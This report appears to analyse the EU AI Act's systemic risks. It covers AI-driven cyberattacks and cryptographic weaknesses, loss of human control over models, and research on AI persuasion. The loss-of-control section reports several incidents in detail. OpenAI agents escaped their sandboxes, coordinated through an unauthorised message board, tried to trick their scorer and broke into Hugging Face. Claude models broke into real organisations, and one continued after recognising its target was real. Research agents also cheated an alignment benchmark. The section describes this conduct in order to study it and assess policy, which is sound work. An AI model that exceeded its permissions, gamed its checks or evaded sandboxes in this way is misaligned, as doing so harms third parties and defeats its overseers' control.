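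In June 2026, the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned in a joint statement on AI-enabled attacks that "the timeline is not years, it is months," according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. In August, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, published an open letter with a similar warning. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that the companies expected hospitals and water treatment plants to be among the targets.

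The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) links the letter to several recent breaches involving advanced models, including one in July in which OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked the AI company Hugging Face. No criminal directed that attack, so it is better evidence of the models' capabilities than of criminal misuse.

### Weaknesses in encryption

Encryption turns data into a form that only someone with the right key can read. Banks, websites and messaging apps also rely on digital signatures, which show who sent a message or published a software update. Both depend on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. The widely used RSA method, for example, depends on how hard it is to find the two prime numbers that multiply to give a very large number, which has about 309 digits in a 1,024-bit key.

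If someone finds a shortcut through the mathematics behind a cryptographic method, developers cannot fix it as they would a programming mistake. Everyone who uses the method has to switch to a longer key or a different method. In 2026, AI models helped researchers find several such shortcuts.

| Announced in 2026 | Developer | Finding | Effect on systems in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Anthropic | Better attacks on HAWK, a new signature scheme, and on a shortened version of the AES cipher | None at present |
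| November | Google DeepMind | Two cheaper attacks on 1,024-bit RSA | Old keys are weaker; keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure |
| November | Anthropic | A theoretical quantum attack on some lattice-based encryption | No practical effect at present |
| December | Anthropic and OpenAI | Undisclosed weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet | No immediate threat, according to both companies |

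Mythos Preview produced the July findings, described in Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, scrambles data in 10 to 14 rounds. Researchers attack versions with fewer rounds to gauge the full cipher's safety margin.

Outsiders could easily check the HAWK result, because the attack takes only a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme and anyone can run the code to see whether it recovers the keys. The AES result is harder to check, as the cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), because it speeds up an attack that is still too slow to demonstrate. Even when a computer can verify a proof, a human expert often has to confirm that the theorem describes the right problem.

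Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that the company's agents worked with cryptographers to cut the cost of forging signatures and factoring 1024-bit RSA keys. The main danger is to old devices and programs that nobody has updated.

Anthropic's November result concerned post-quantum cryptography, newer methods meant to withstand quantum computers, which could one day break RSA. Some of these methods use lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Turing Award-winning cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, wrote that the attack would need astronomical quantum resources to threaten the systems people use today. Anthropic agreed that the attack had no practical consequences, but said it lowered long-term confidence in one type of lattice.

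The undisclosed weaknesses caused much more alarm. On 2 December, three US bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the three bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat. The NSA, which breaks foreign codes and protects American secrets, also urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately.

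Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. These weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, but they do not affect the American post-quantum standards. The companies have restricted access to the findings and will not publish their methods. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used encryption.

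The companies' plans suggest they take the problem seriously. They had expected moving their systems to post-quantum methods to take several more years, but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027. By comparison, a US order from June 2026 gives federal agencies until 2030 to change how their most important systems exchange keys, and until 2035 to complete the transition.

Neither the companies nor the government has named the affected methods. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects the clues available by 7 December. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had been briefed, advised people to assume that the weaknesses affect both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, another common method. The software developer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the NSA's guidance that the discovery might be a way to attack 256-bit elliptic curves without a quantum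 computer. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him one such curve, P-256, was "broken".

Cryptographers use the word "broken" more broadly than most people do. They may call a method broken when someone finds an attack that takes 2^110 steps instead of the expected 2^128. That is about 260,000 times faster, but a computer that performs a billion billion steps a second would still need about 41 million years. These figures are illustrative because nobody has published the cost of the real attack. Experts quoted on 3 December in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still advised businesses to change to the new methods quickly.

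One reason to act quickly is that attackers can copy encrypted data now and read it later. Suppose an attacker copies a medical record that must stay secret for 20 years. If anyone learns to break its encryption within that time, the attacker can read it, even if the hospital has since switched to a different encryption method.

The uncertainty itself did harm. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged while shares in cybersecurity companies soared. The public had no evidence of an attack, only announcements that left out what was at risk.

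### Attacks so far

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre saw "a marked rise" in activity by attackers using AI agents from September 2026, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. The centre found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

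Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is about 52 reports a day, up from fewer than seven. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the figures do not show how many. They also count reports rather than attacks, so a single break-in at a software supplier could lead dozens of its customers to file reports in the same week.

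On 5 December, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October (Newsweek, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks*, 2026). The warning is evidence of a threat but does not measure damage, since such campaigns do not always succeed.

It is hard to tell whether an attacker used AI, because the traces investigators find, such as login attempts and malicious programs, may look the same whether a person or a model produced them. The company that runs a model can see users' requests, but if attackers run an open model on their own computers, nobody else can see theirs. Official figures on AI-assisted attacks could therefore miss some of them and include attacks that did not involve AI.

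A series of outages in November shows how easily people can blame AI for failures with other causes. Between 11 and 17 November, Microsoft 365, Apple, the bank JPMorgan Chase and the NSA all had failures, and a network fault grounded flights across the United States. The Associated Press reports in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that the government and the companies had no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages. AI may have contributed indirectly, because organisations are hurrying to repair flaws that models have found, and hasty repairs can cause failures. The US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to such repairs.

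Many of the open models that criminals use are probably not advanced enough to fall under the AI Act's systemic-risk duties. Providers of frontier models can do more about resold access, for example by checking who their customers are and closing accounts that many strangers share.

### The Commission's action plan

The European Commission published its action plan on cybersecurity and AI on 7 July 2026. The plan is a policy document, not a law. The Commission's summary, *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, names three objectives: to promote the safe and responsible use of advanced AI, to strengthen the EU's cybersecurity and resilience, and to expand Europe's own AI capabilities for cybersecurity.

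| Measure | Responsible | Planned for |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint for access to advanced models | Commission and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Last quarter of 2026 |
| Secure testing platform | ENISA and the Joint Research Centre | Last quarter of 2026 |
| Pilot campaign to repair critical open-source software | ENISA and partners | Last quarter of 2026 |
| Competition to develop AI that helps repair flaws | Commission | Last quarter of 2026 |
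| European capacity to evaluate models | Commission | 2027 |

The Commission wants independent experts to evaluate more models before they enter the EU market. The Code already calls for qualified external evaluators, but most of the leading ones are based outside the EU. The Commission will therefore propose criteria for evaluators and fund a European evaluation capacity, which must cover cybersecurity and will not be available before 2027. A bad result would not by itself keep a model off the market, because the new capacity will not be a licensing body. The AI Office could still use the result when deciding whether to demand better safeguards or restrict the model.

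The blueprint is meant to help European organisations get access to models that providers offer only to selected users. Officials would set criteria for different applicants, such as public authorities, infrastructure operators and researchers, along with security requirements to keep attackers from gaining access. They would also plan for a provider or a foreign government withdrawing a model. But the blueprint will be guidance and create no new obligations, so a provider could still refuse a European hospital that met every criterion.

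Organisations will use the testing platform to try out AI tools in simulated networks before using them on real ones. A water company, for example, could check whether a model repairs a flaw without shutting down the pumps. Participants will need their own access to a model and will have to pay their own costs. The platform will therefore help organisations that already have access more than those that providers have turned away.

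Much of the plan concerns fixing software flaws. The Commission wants organisations to install patches faster and ENISA to give clearer advice on which flaws to fix first. It also plans to match open-source projects with sponsors that can offer skilled people or AI tools. This is sensible because nearly all software contains open-source components, and one volunteer may maintain code that thousands of companies use. A separate law, the Cyber Resilience Act, will require manufacturers to handle flaws systematically throughout a product's life, but it does not fully apply until 11 December 2027.

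The Commission expects the skills of frontier models to spread, because open models keep improving and are catching up with the leading ones. In time, cyber criminals could use these skills for more complex attacks. The Commission still encourages defenders to start using open models now, since these are available without anyone's permission and so give Europe a fallback for defence.

### Europe's reliance on American models

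Companies outside the EU, mainly in the United States, develop most frontier cyber capabilities. The European Commission complains that providers often do not explain how they choose who gets access, and warns that Europe could remain "a vulnerable user of frontier AI systems made elsewhere".

This dependence is awkward in security work, where defenders may have to give a model details of their own weaknesses. A European power company that uses an American model to search its control software for flaws may have to send that software to a foreign company's servers. Running the model in a European data centre would reduce this problem, if the provider allowed it. A company that relied on one model for repairs and then lost access would also have to test a replacement while attackers continued to work.

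The Commission's long-term answer is a European frontier model, which it thinks would require hundreds of billions of euros, mostly from private investors. Under the current long-term budget, it is spending €200 million, at most a thousandth of that sum, on AI-based cybersecurity technology. This pays for defensive tools, which can still be useful but cannot make Europe independent of American providers.

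The encryption findings also showed this dependence. Anthropic and OpenAI reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. Their statement mentions no European authority, although European banks and hospitals use much of the same encryption.

### The dispute over restricted access

The main argument for restricting access is that it gives defenders a head start, but this may be short. If open models trailed Mythos Preview by 5.7 months, the lag The Decoder reported for offensive cyber tasks, they would have caught up around the end of September 2026, before the last quarter of the year, when the Commission planned to finish its blueprint. British officials also began to see more attacks in September, but they found nothing novel in them, so the timing does not show that open models with frontier skills caused the rise.

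When providers vet access to their best model, a regional hospital may have to wait while a large bank uses it to search its own systems for flaws. The wait matters less for shared software, because if the maintainer of a common web server uses early access to repair a flaw, the patch protects every hospital that installs it. Such patches do not help with a program that one hospital commissioned for itself, or with equipment whose manufacturer no longer exists. Providers could therefore give priority to maintainers of shared software and then to operators of critical services, instead of favouring their largest customers.

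Critics also worry that restrictions will slow research, although the effect depends largely on what is restricted. Goldwasser supports careful disclosure when a discovery threatens encryption in use, because defenders need time to respond, but she opposes slowing the research itself. People trust modern cryptography largely because researchers have spent decades publicly trying to break it, and nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay within one country or a few companies. Goldwasser has a commercial interest in the field because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument does not depend on that interest.

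The joint statement gives her argument some support. If two companies separately found weaknesses within a few months, a third laboratory with an equally good model might find them too. The evidence would be stronger if the companies had said whether they found the same weaknesses.

Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), sees a further reason to continue. He calls this an ideal time for AI to become good at attacking encryption, because the world is already replacing its old methods. Finding a weakness in a new scheme such as HAWK before companies build it into their products is much cheaper than replacing the scheme in millions of devices afterwards. Green's argument is weaker for RSA and elliptic curves, which existing devices already use.

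The US government may be moving in the opposite direction. According to Soghoian, Reuters reported on 6 December that the NSA had already shut down the companies' AI research on cryptography and proposed rules for future work. The rules would include security clearances and give the agency a "first look" at findings. Two days later, the NSA disputed reports that it had asked companies to pause such research (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The joint statement did not announce a pause.

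Soghoian thinks stopping the companies' research would be unwise and doubts it would work, since other laboratories could continue. He also objects to the secrecy, because organisations that do not know which methods are weak may replace the wrong systems first or rush changes that cause outages. He would brief independent cryptographers and let them speak publicly. Officials could name the affected methods without publishing details of how to break them, which could help attackers. A "first look" would also create a conflict of interest, since the NSA could use an undisclosed weakness to read foreign communications while European companies still relied on the same encryption.

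## Loss of human control over models

The Code of Practice defines loss of control as the risk of people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Samwald and colleagues define the other three specified risks by what a model enables, such as a cyberattack or a manipulation campaign, which usually involves someone misusing the model. Loss of control can happen even if nobody has bad intentions.

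The three abilities can fail separately. Suppose a company lets an AI agent manage its servers. The company cannot direct the agent if the agent deletes files it was told to keep. It cannot modify the agent if further training fails to change that behavior, and it cannot shut the agent down if copies keep running on other people's machines. Control must also be reliable. An agent that obeys 99 out of 100 stop orders will probably pass a short test, but a company that gives it 1,000 such orders a year should expect about ten failures.

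The Code lists possible causes of loss of control, including deception, self-replication, automated AI research, resistance to changes in a model's goals, and misalignment. Misalignment means that a model's behaviour departs from what people intend or value.

### Rule-breaking, resistance and delegation

People use "loss of control" for three situations that need different evidence and different remedies.

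| Situation | Example | Can people still stop the model? | Does the Code's definition fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent exceeds its permissions while pursuing its task | An agent told to repair a program uses a colleague's password to reach a locked server | Usually, once somebody notices | Yes, if people can no longer rely on it to follow instructions |
| A model resists correction | An agent disables the program that would shut it down | Not reliably | Yes |
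| People hand over decisions by choice | A grid operator lets a model balance the electricity supply until no employee can do it by hand | In principle, at a growing cost | Unclear |

An agent that exceeds its permissions may still stop when told to, so evidence that agents break rules to finish a task does not show that they would also resist a shutdown. Resistance to correction is more dangerous because people can no longer fix the problem by noticing it and intervening.

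When people hand over decisions to a model, it may be doing exactly what they asked. A grid operator that relies on a model has given up control voluntarily and could train new staff to take it back, so the Code's definition of loss of control fits this case poorly. But being able to switch off the model is little use to a company that cannot run the grid without it. People also openly disagree about how far delegation should go. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, opposes handing society over to AI by default, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026).

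### Why useful agents carry the risk

An agent can cause serious harm against its instructions only if it has the capability, the propensity and the affordance to do so. The Code's list of risk sources includes capabilities such as working autonomously and planning over long periods, propensities such as "lawlessness" and power-seeking, and affordances such as access to tools and computing power. An agent that could break into a server but never tries does no harm of this kind, and neither does one that tries but has no way to reach the server.

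A calculation with invented numbers shows how the factors combine. Suppose agents carry out ten million tasks a day and try to get round a restriction in one task out of 10,000. In 1% of tasks they have access to something important, and half of their attempts succeed:

10,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 5 serious incidents a day

If customers gave agents such access in 20% of tasks and better models succeeded 90% of the time, the total would rise to 180 a day. Developers would have to make the attempts 36 times rarer, or one in 360,000 tasks, to bring it back to five.

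Customers have good reasons to give agents more access. A coding agent, for example, saves little time if a programmer has to approve every command. 虎嗅网 reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours on their own in October 2026, up from 23% in March. The autonomy that customers pay for thus supplies both the capability and the affordance for loss of control. Developers can still limit access and monitor agents, but both measures make agents less useful, so the risk depends heavily on the agents' propensities.

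The multiplication also wrongly treats the factors as independent. A sufficiently capable agent can obtain access that nobody gave it, as happened at OpenAI in the summer of 2026.

### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit software flaws. It ran the tests in sandboxes, virtual computers meant to keep a model's actions from affecting anything outside them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models escaped the sandboxes, took over parts of the company's research infrastructure and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data.

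Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had solved before the incident, and some of those 198 may have had no solution. Agents that were stuck on these tasks looked for answers elsewhere. Although OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, they found a way to leave messages for one another and divided up the work. Of the tasks they discussed, 93% were among the 198 unsolved ones.

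METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research examined about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July, and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their most common reason was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. They tried to hide evidence of cheating from the scorer but only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

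Most agents had already found the correct answers by cheating, but they had read that the scorer would also check their method. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check it, so breaking into Hugging Face did not raise their scores.

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also copied some private test data into a public dataset. The Decoder reports that the agents took about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, and that credentials on four other platforms were compromised. OpenAI found no effect on its products or its customers' data.

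OpenAI missed several chances to stop this earlier. One of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May. On 4 July, the agents' activity caused an internal service to fail. The company removed the weaknesses it knew about and rebuilt the service, but the people in charge did not understand what the agents had been doing. Agents regained access to the internet on 8 July, the day of the rebuild. An alert on 19 July finally led OpenAI to investigate, three days after Hugging Face had made the intrusion public.

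OpenAI attributed the incident partly to the models' behaviour, which included cheating to get higher scores, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission and adopting other agents' goals. One agent hesitated because the attack seemed unauthorised, then continued when another agent told it to go ahead. OpenAI's training of the models may have encouraged some of this behaviour. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a training run in which agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings.

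OpenAI also criticised its own precautions. The tests ran without the safeguards it uses in its public products. In a later evaluation, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. OpenAI also found that its current monitoring system, which reads agents' reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but the tests had no such monitoring. The company paused some of its training, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August.

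### Claude's access to three organisations

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models broke into the real systems of a total of three organisations. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that supplied the test environments. The models mostly treated the real systems as part of the exercise.

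In the most serious incident, Claude took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, it published a malicious program that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from that system to get into more of the company's systems. The third incident involved one company's web application. None of the organisations Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed anything.

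The three models behaved differently when they saw signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised in all four of its runs that the company it was attacking was real, but continued. In two, it reasoned that the company must still be part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 noted that publishing the program on the real internet would be wrong, then decided it was in a simulation, partly because the systems showed the year as 2026. The newest model, built for internal research, stopped when it concluded that its target was real.

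Anthropic judged these incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and saw no evidence that any model was pursuing a goal of its own. That judgment is reasonable for the open connection but less convincing for Opus 4.7, which kept going after working out that the company was real. Anthropic hopes that newer models respond better but acknowledges that three isolated incidents cannot establish this.

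Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, or about 43 such break-ins per million runs. The rate in ordinary use could be very different, because Claude was told in these tests to break into something and ran without the safeguards that Anthropic applies to its public models.

### AI that does AI research

Agents that can work alone for hours can also do research on AI, including alignment research, which looks for ways to make models behave as people intend. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten known alignment failures, including deception, vulnerability to jailbreaks and sycophancy (a tendency to give in to a user's mistaken beliefs).

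Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes and used the results to plan its next attempt. A separate program measured how far each method moved the model from its original score towards a perfect one:

share of the gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

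A method that raises a score from 60% to 80% closes half the gap to 100%. For each failure, Chen and colleagues took the geometric mean of the results of three to five tests, which favours methods that work on all of them. Closing half the gap on each of two tests gives 0.5, while closing 90% on one and 10% on the other gives only 0.3.

The best methods reduced all ten failures, including on tests the agents had never seen, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to develop proposals for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

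That comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But an agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150, so the agents would be useful even if their ideas were much worse on average.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours of work, the best resulting model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training. If this holds more widely, developers could use each generation of models to help align a stronger one. So far, the result covers only the ten failures that Chen and colleagues measured.

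Chen and colleagues also identified cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts (2.4%), mostly by agents that resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. The researchers did not report a method from any of these attempts as a success. However, the monitor that confirmed the cheating was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have missed the same things as the agents.

Agents can use the same research skills to make models more capable. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models, expressed as log-perplexity:

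log-perplexity = average of −ln(p)

Here, p is the probability that the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next, so a lower result is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and an unreleased model 0.732, according to 自由時報's *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026). If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct piece of text a probability of about 37%, and the new model gave it about 48%.

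Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects that an "avalanche" of advances in pretraining, the first stage of training, could begin as soon as 2027. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that progress had already sped up. Log-perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

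These figures do not show how much of the improvement came from AI. A forum comment in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests a more ordinary explanation, that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of human research at once. A single break in the trend at one company fits that explanation about as well as it fits automated research.

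There is a similar dispute about Anthropic. 虎嗅网 reports that METR estimated the capabilities of Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as the earlier trend. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread begun in 2024, points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Coding agents were too weak at the time to explain that change. Anthropic may simply have had the same improvement about a year later.

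Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, gives AI more of the credit, accepting that it has already sped up AI research and expecting full automation sooner than before. But Davidson separates this from the claim that progress would then keep accelerating. That would require better models to provide more research labour, the extra labour to produce more research, and the research to lead to still better models. A shortage of computing power could break this loop. If a company had ten times as many AI researchers but no more chips, many of them would have to wait to run their experiments.

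### Why evaluation could fall behind

Faster research causes problems if it produces new models faster than people can find out how they behave, even if the acceleration eventually stops.

In the study by Chen and colleagues, each attempt took about 30 minutes, so the agents could try hundreds of ideas. More serious failures may appear only when an agent works for several days. Chen and colleagues therefore warn that alignment could improve more slowly than capability, which is easier to get feedback on. Developers also have no test for a failure that nobody has seen.

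Rare failures take a lot of testing to find. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 tasks, testers need to run about 30,000 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. They can run many tasks at once, but if the failure appears only in week-long tasks, they have to wait at least a week for a result.

The Code considers at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, appropriate for evaluating most systemic risks. Four weeks is about 8% of the time between models if a company produces a much better model every year, and two thirds of it if the company produces one every six weeks. If it produces one every three weeks, the next model is ready before evaluators have finished evaluating the last one, so the company must slow down or rely on what it knows about an older model.

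Testing a model just before release would not be enough, because a company can use it for internal research long before then. OpenAI's internal research model, which had no customers, broke into another company's systems. Under the Code, signatories assess risks throughout a model's lifecycle, including development, but the fullest assessment may come only just before release.

Pachocki proposes that developers agree on limits based partly on log-perplexity, and cross each limit only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan agrees that people must prevent AI from repeatedly improving itself without human oversight, but sees drawbacks in basing limits on this measure. The measure leaves out reinforcement learning, which OpenAI linked to some of the behaviour behind the Hugging Face incident.

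### Is loss of control a systemic risk now?

Signatories must assess loss of control whatever the evidence shows, so the evidence mainly helps them judge how likely the risk is and how much effort it deserves.

Sceptics can explain most of the 2026 incidents as ordinary engineering failures. Anthropic left a connection open. OpenAI ran dangerous tests without its usual safeguards and gave its agents tasks that may have been impossible. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI was also able to stop the tests once it understood what was happening. On this view, companies need better sandboxes and monitoring more than a theory about uncontrollable AI.

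These explanations are largely correct, but agents, unlike most faulty machines, can find a way around a repair. OpenAI closed the weaknesses it knew about, and its agents found another route the same day. Although the agents had no malicious intent, they still took Hugging Face's private data. A mistaken belief cannot explain everything either, since some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was unauthorised and still took part, while others refused.

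The incidents are strong evidence that agents can exceed their permissions and harm outsiders, but much weaker evidence that they resist correction. Agents tried to mislead an automatic scorer, but neither company reported that a model had resisted an attempt to shut it down. The independent investigation covered only one week and did not assess the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, so it cannot rule out worse behaviour at other times. The incidents are hardly relevant to the risk of people choosing to hand decisions over to models.

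The incidents also differ in how well they fit the Act's definition of systemic risk. OpenAI's agents combined several previously unknown software flaws, which probably takes a very advanced model. Claude mostly used basic methods against poorly protected systems, so that danger is less clearly specific to high-impact capabilities. Both incidents did limited damage, so any argument for a significant impact on the Union market depends on what could foreseeably happen if agents behaved the same way with access to a hospital network or a payment system.

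That makes the time between the first warning and the response especially important. At OpenAI, this delay was almost eight weeks. The company now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot rule out a severe alert within 30 minutes, and it eventually wants fully automatic shutdowns for the worst cases. These would be much faster than a person reading logs, but they would also move another decision from people to software. If a monitor wrongly stopped an agent that was running a hospital's systems, staff would have to be able to take over.

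## Mass manipulation and other harms to society

The Code of Practice defines harmful manipulation as the risk of enabling "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs". Samwald and colleagues include persuasion, deception and personalised targeting, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. They are particularly concerned about influence that builds up over several exchanges and that people are unaware of or cannot reasonably detect.

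The word "strategic" rules out honest mistakes. "Distortion" is harder to interpret, because the Code lists persuasion among the methods but does not explain when it becomes distortion. One workable test is whether people would still accept the influence if they knew who was behind it and how it worked. Most advertising passes, because viewers can see that a company is paying to sell them something.

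| Case | Harmful manipulation? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives thousands of voters the wrong polling date | No | It is a mistake with no aim behind it |
| A party's chatbot openly defends the party's tax plan with accurate figures | Probably not | Users know who is arguing and can check the figures |
| A phone maker runs a labelled advertisement written by a model | No | It is ordinary advertising |
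| A provider secretly instructs its chatbot to favour one candidate | Yes | The influence is deliberate, hidden and aimed at a large population |
| A lobbyist uses a model to invent evidence that plays on a finance minister's known worries | Yes | It deceives someone who makes high-stakes decisions |

A chatbot can influence people even without a malicious user. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, as Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) note in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. Outsiders can also try to steer a chatbot covertly, for example by planting material for developers to collect as training data. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *Cooperate to detect 'LLM grooming,' EU official tells AI companies* that an EU official has urged AI companies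 to cooperate in detecting this practice.

### The same skill in teaching and correcting errors

A model needs similar skills to teach and to persuade. To explain compound interest to a 12-year-old or change a voter's mind about a tax, it has to work out what the person believes and which reason might change that belief.

Persuasion can also correct false beliefs. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. If people's answers follow a bell curve, a shift of that size moves someone from the middle of the group past about 17 of every 100 people. A provider that trained its model never to change anyone's mind would lose this benefit and make the model a poor teacher.

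### How persuasive models are

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments, which tested 19 language models on 76,977 adults in the UK. The team included researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model instructed to argue for one side, and then rated the statement again. The statements covered 707 issues, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

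Versions of the test moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points compared with a control group. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a written message from the same model. Between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared newer models with people, using 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most of the debaters later practised against the AI that had beaten them and tried again.

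| Persuader | Average shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | About 13 |

The models' advantage came largely from speed. They wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. A provider could therefore make a chatbot less persuasive by keeping its answers on contested political questions short. But shorter answers would also explain less, and the model would still be about as persuasive as a coached debating champion.

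In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 UK adults to talk with a model about a real petition. In the second of two experiments, the conversations raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The methods that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Arguing with facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions. It was the least effective of eight methods at getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points.

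Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it. A test that measures only opinions could therefore miss a model that is good at mobilising a candidate's existing supporters.

### What makes a model more persuasive

The 2025 experiments also measured how much different changes to a model or its instructions increased persuasion.

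| Change | Added persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much training compute | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, compared with an older one of similar size | 3.5 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive reply, used with open models | 2.3 |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Personal information about the user | 0.4 |

Personal information added little, although personalised targeting is one of the methods the Code names. Training after the first stage mattered more than model size. Hackenburg and colleagues had a small open model write at least 12 possible replies and send the one that a second model rated most persuasive. This raised its persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

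This result weakens the link between manipulation and the most advanced models. A provider could therefore argue, under the Act's definition alone, that the risk is not systemic, but signatories of the Code must still assess it.

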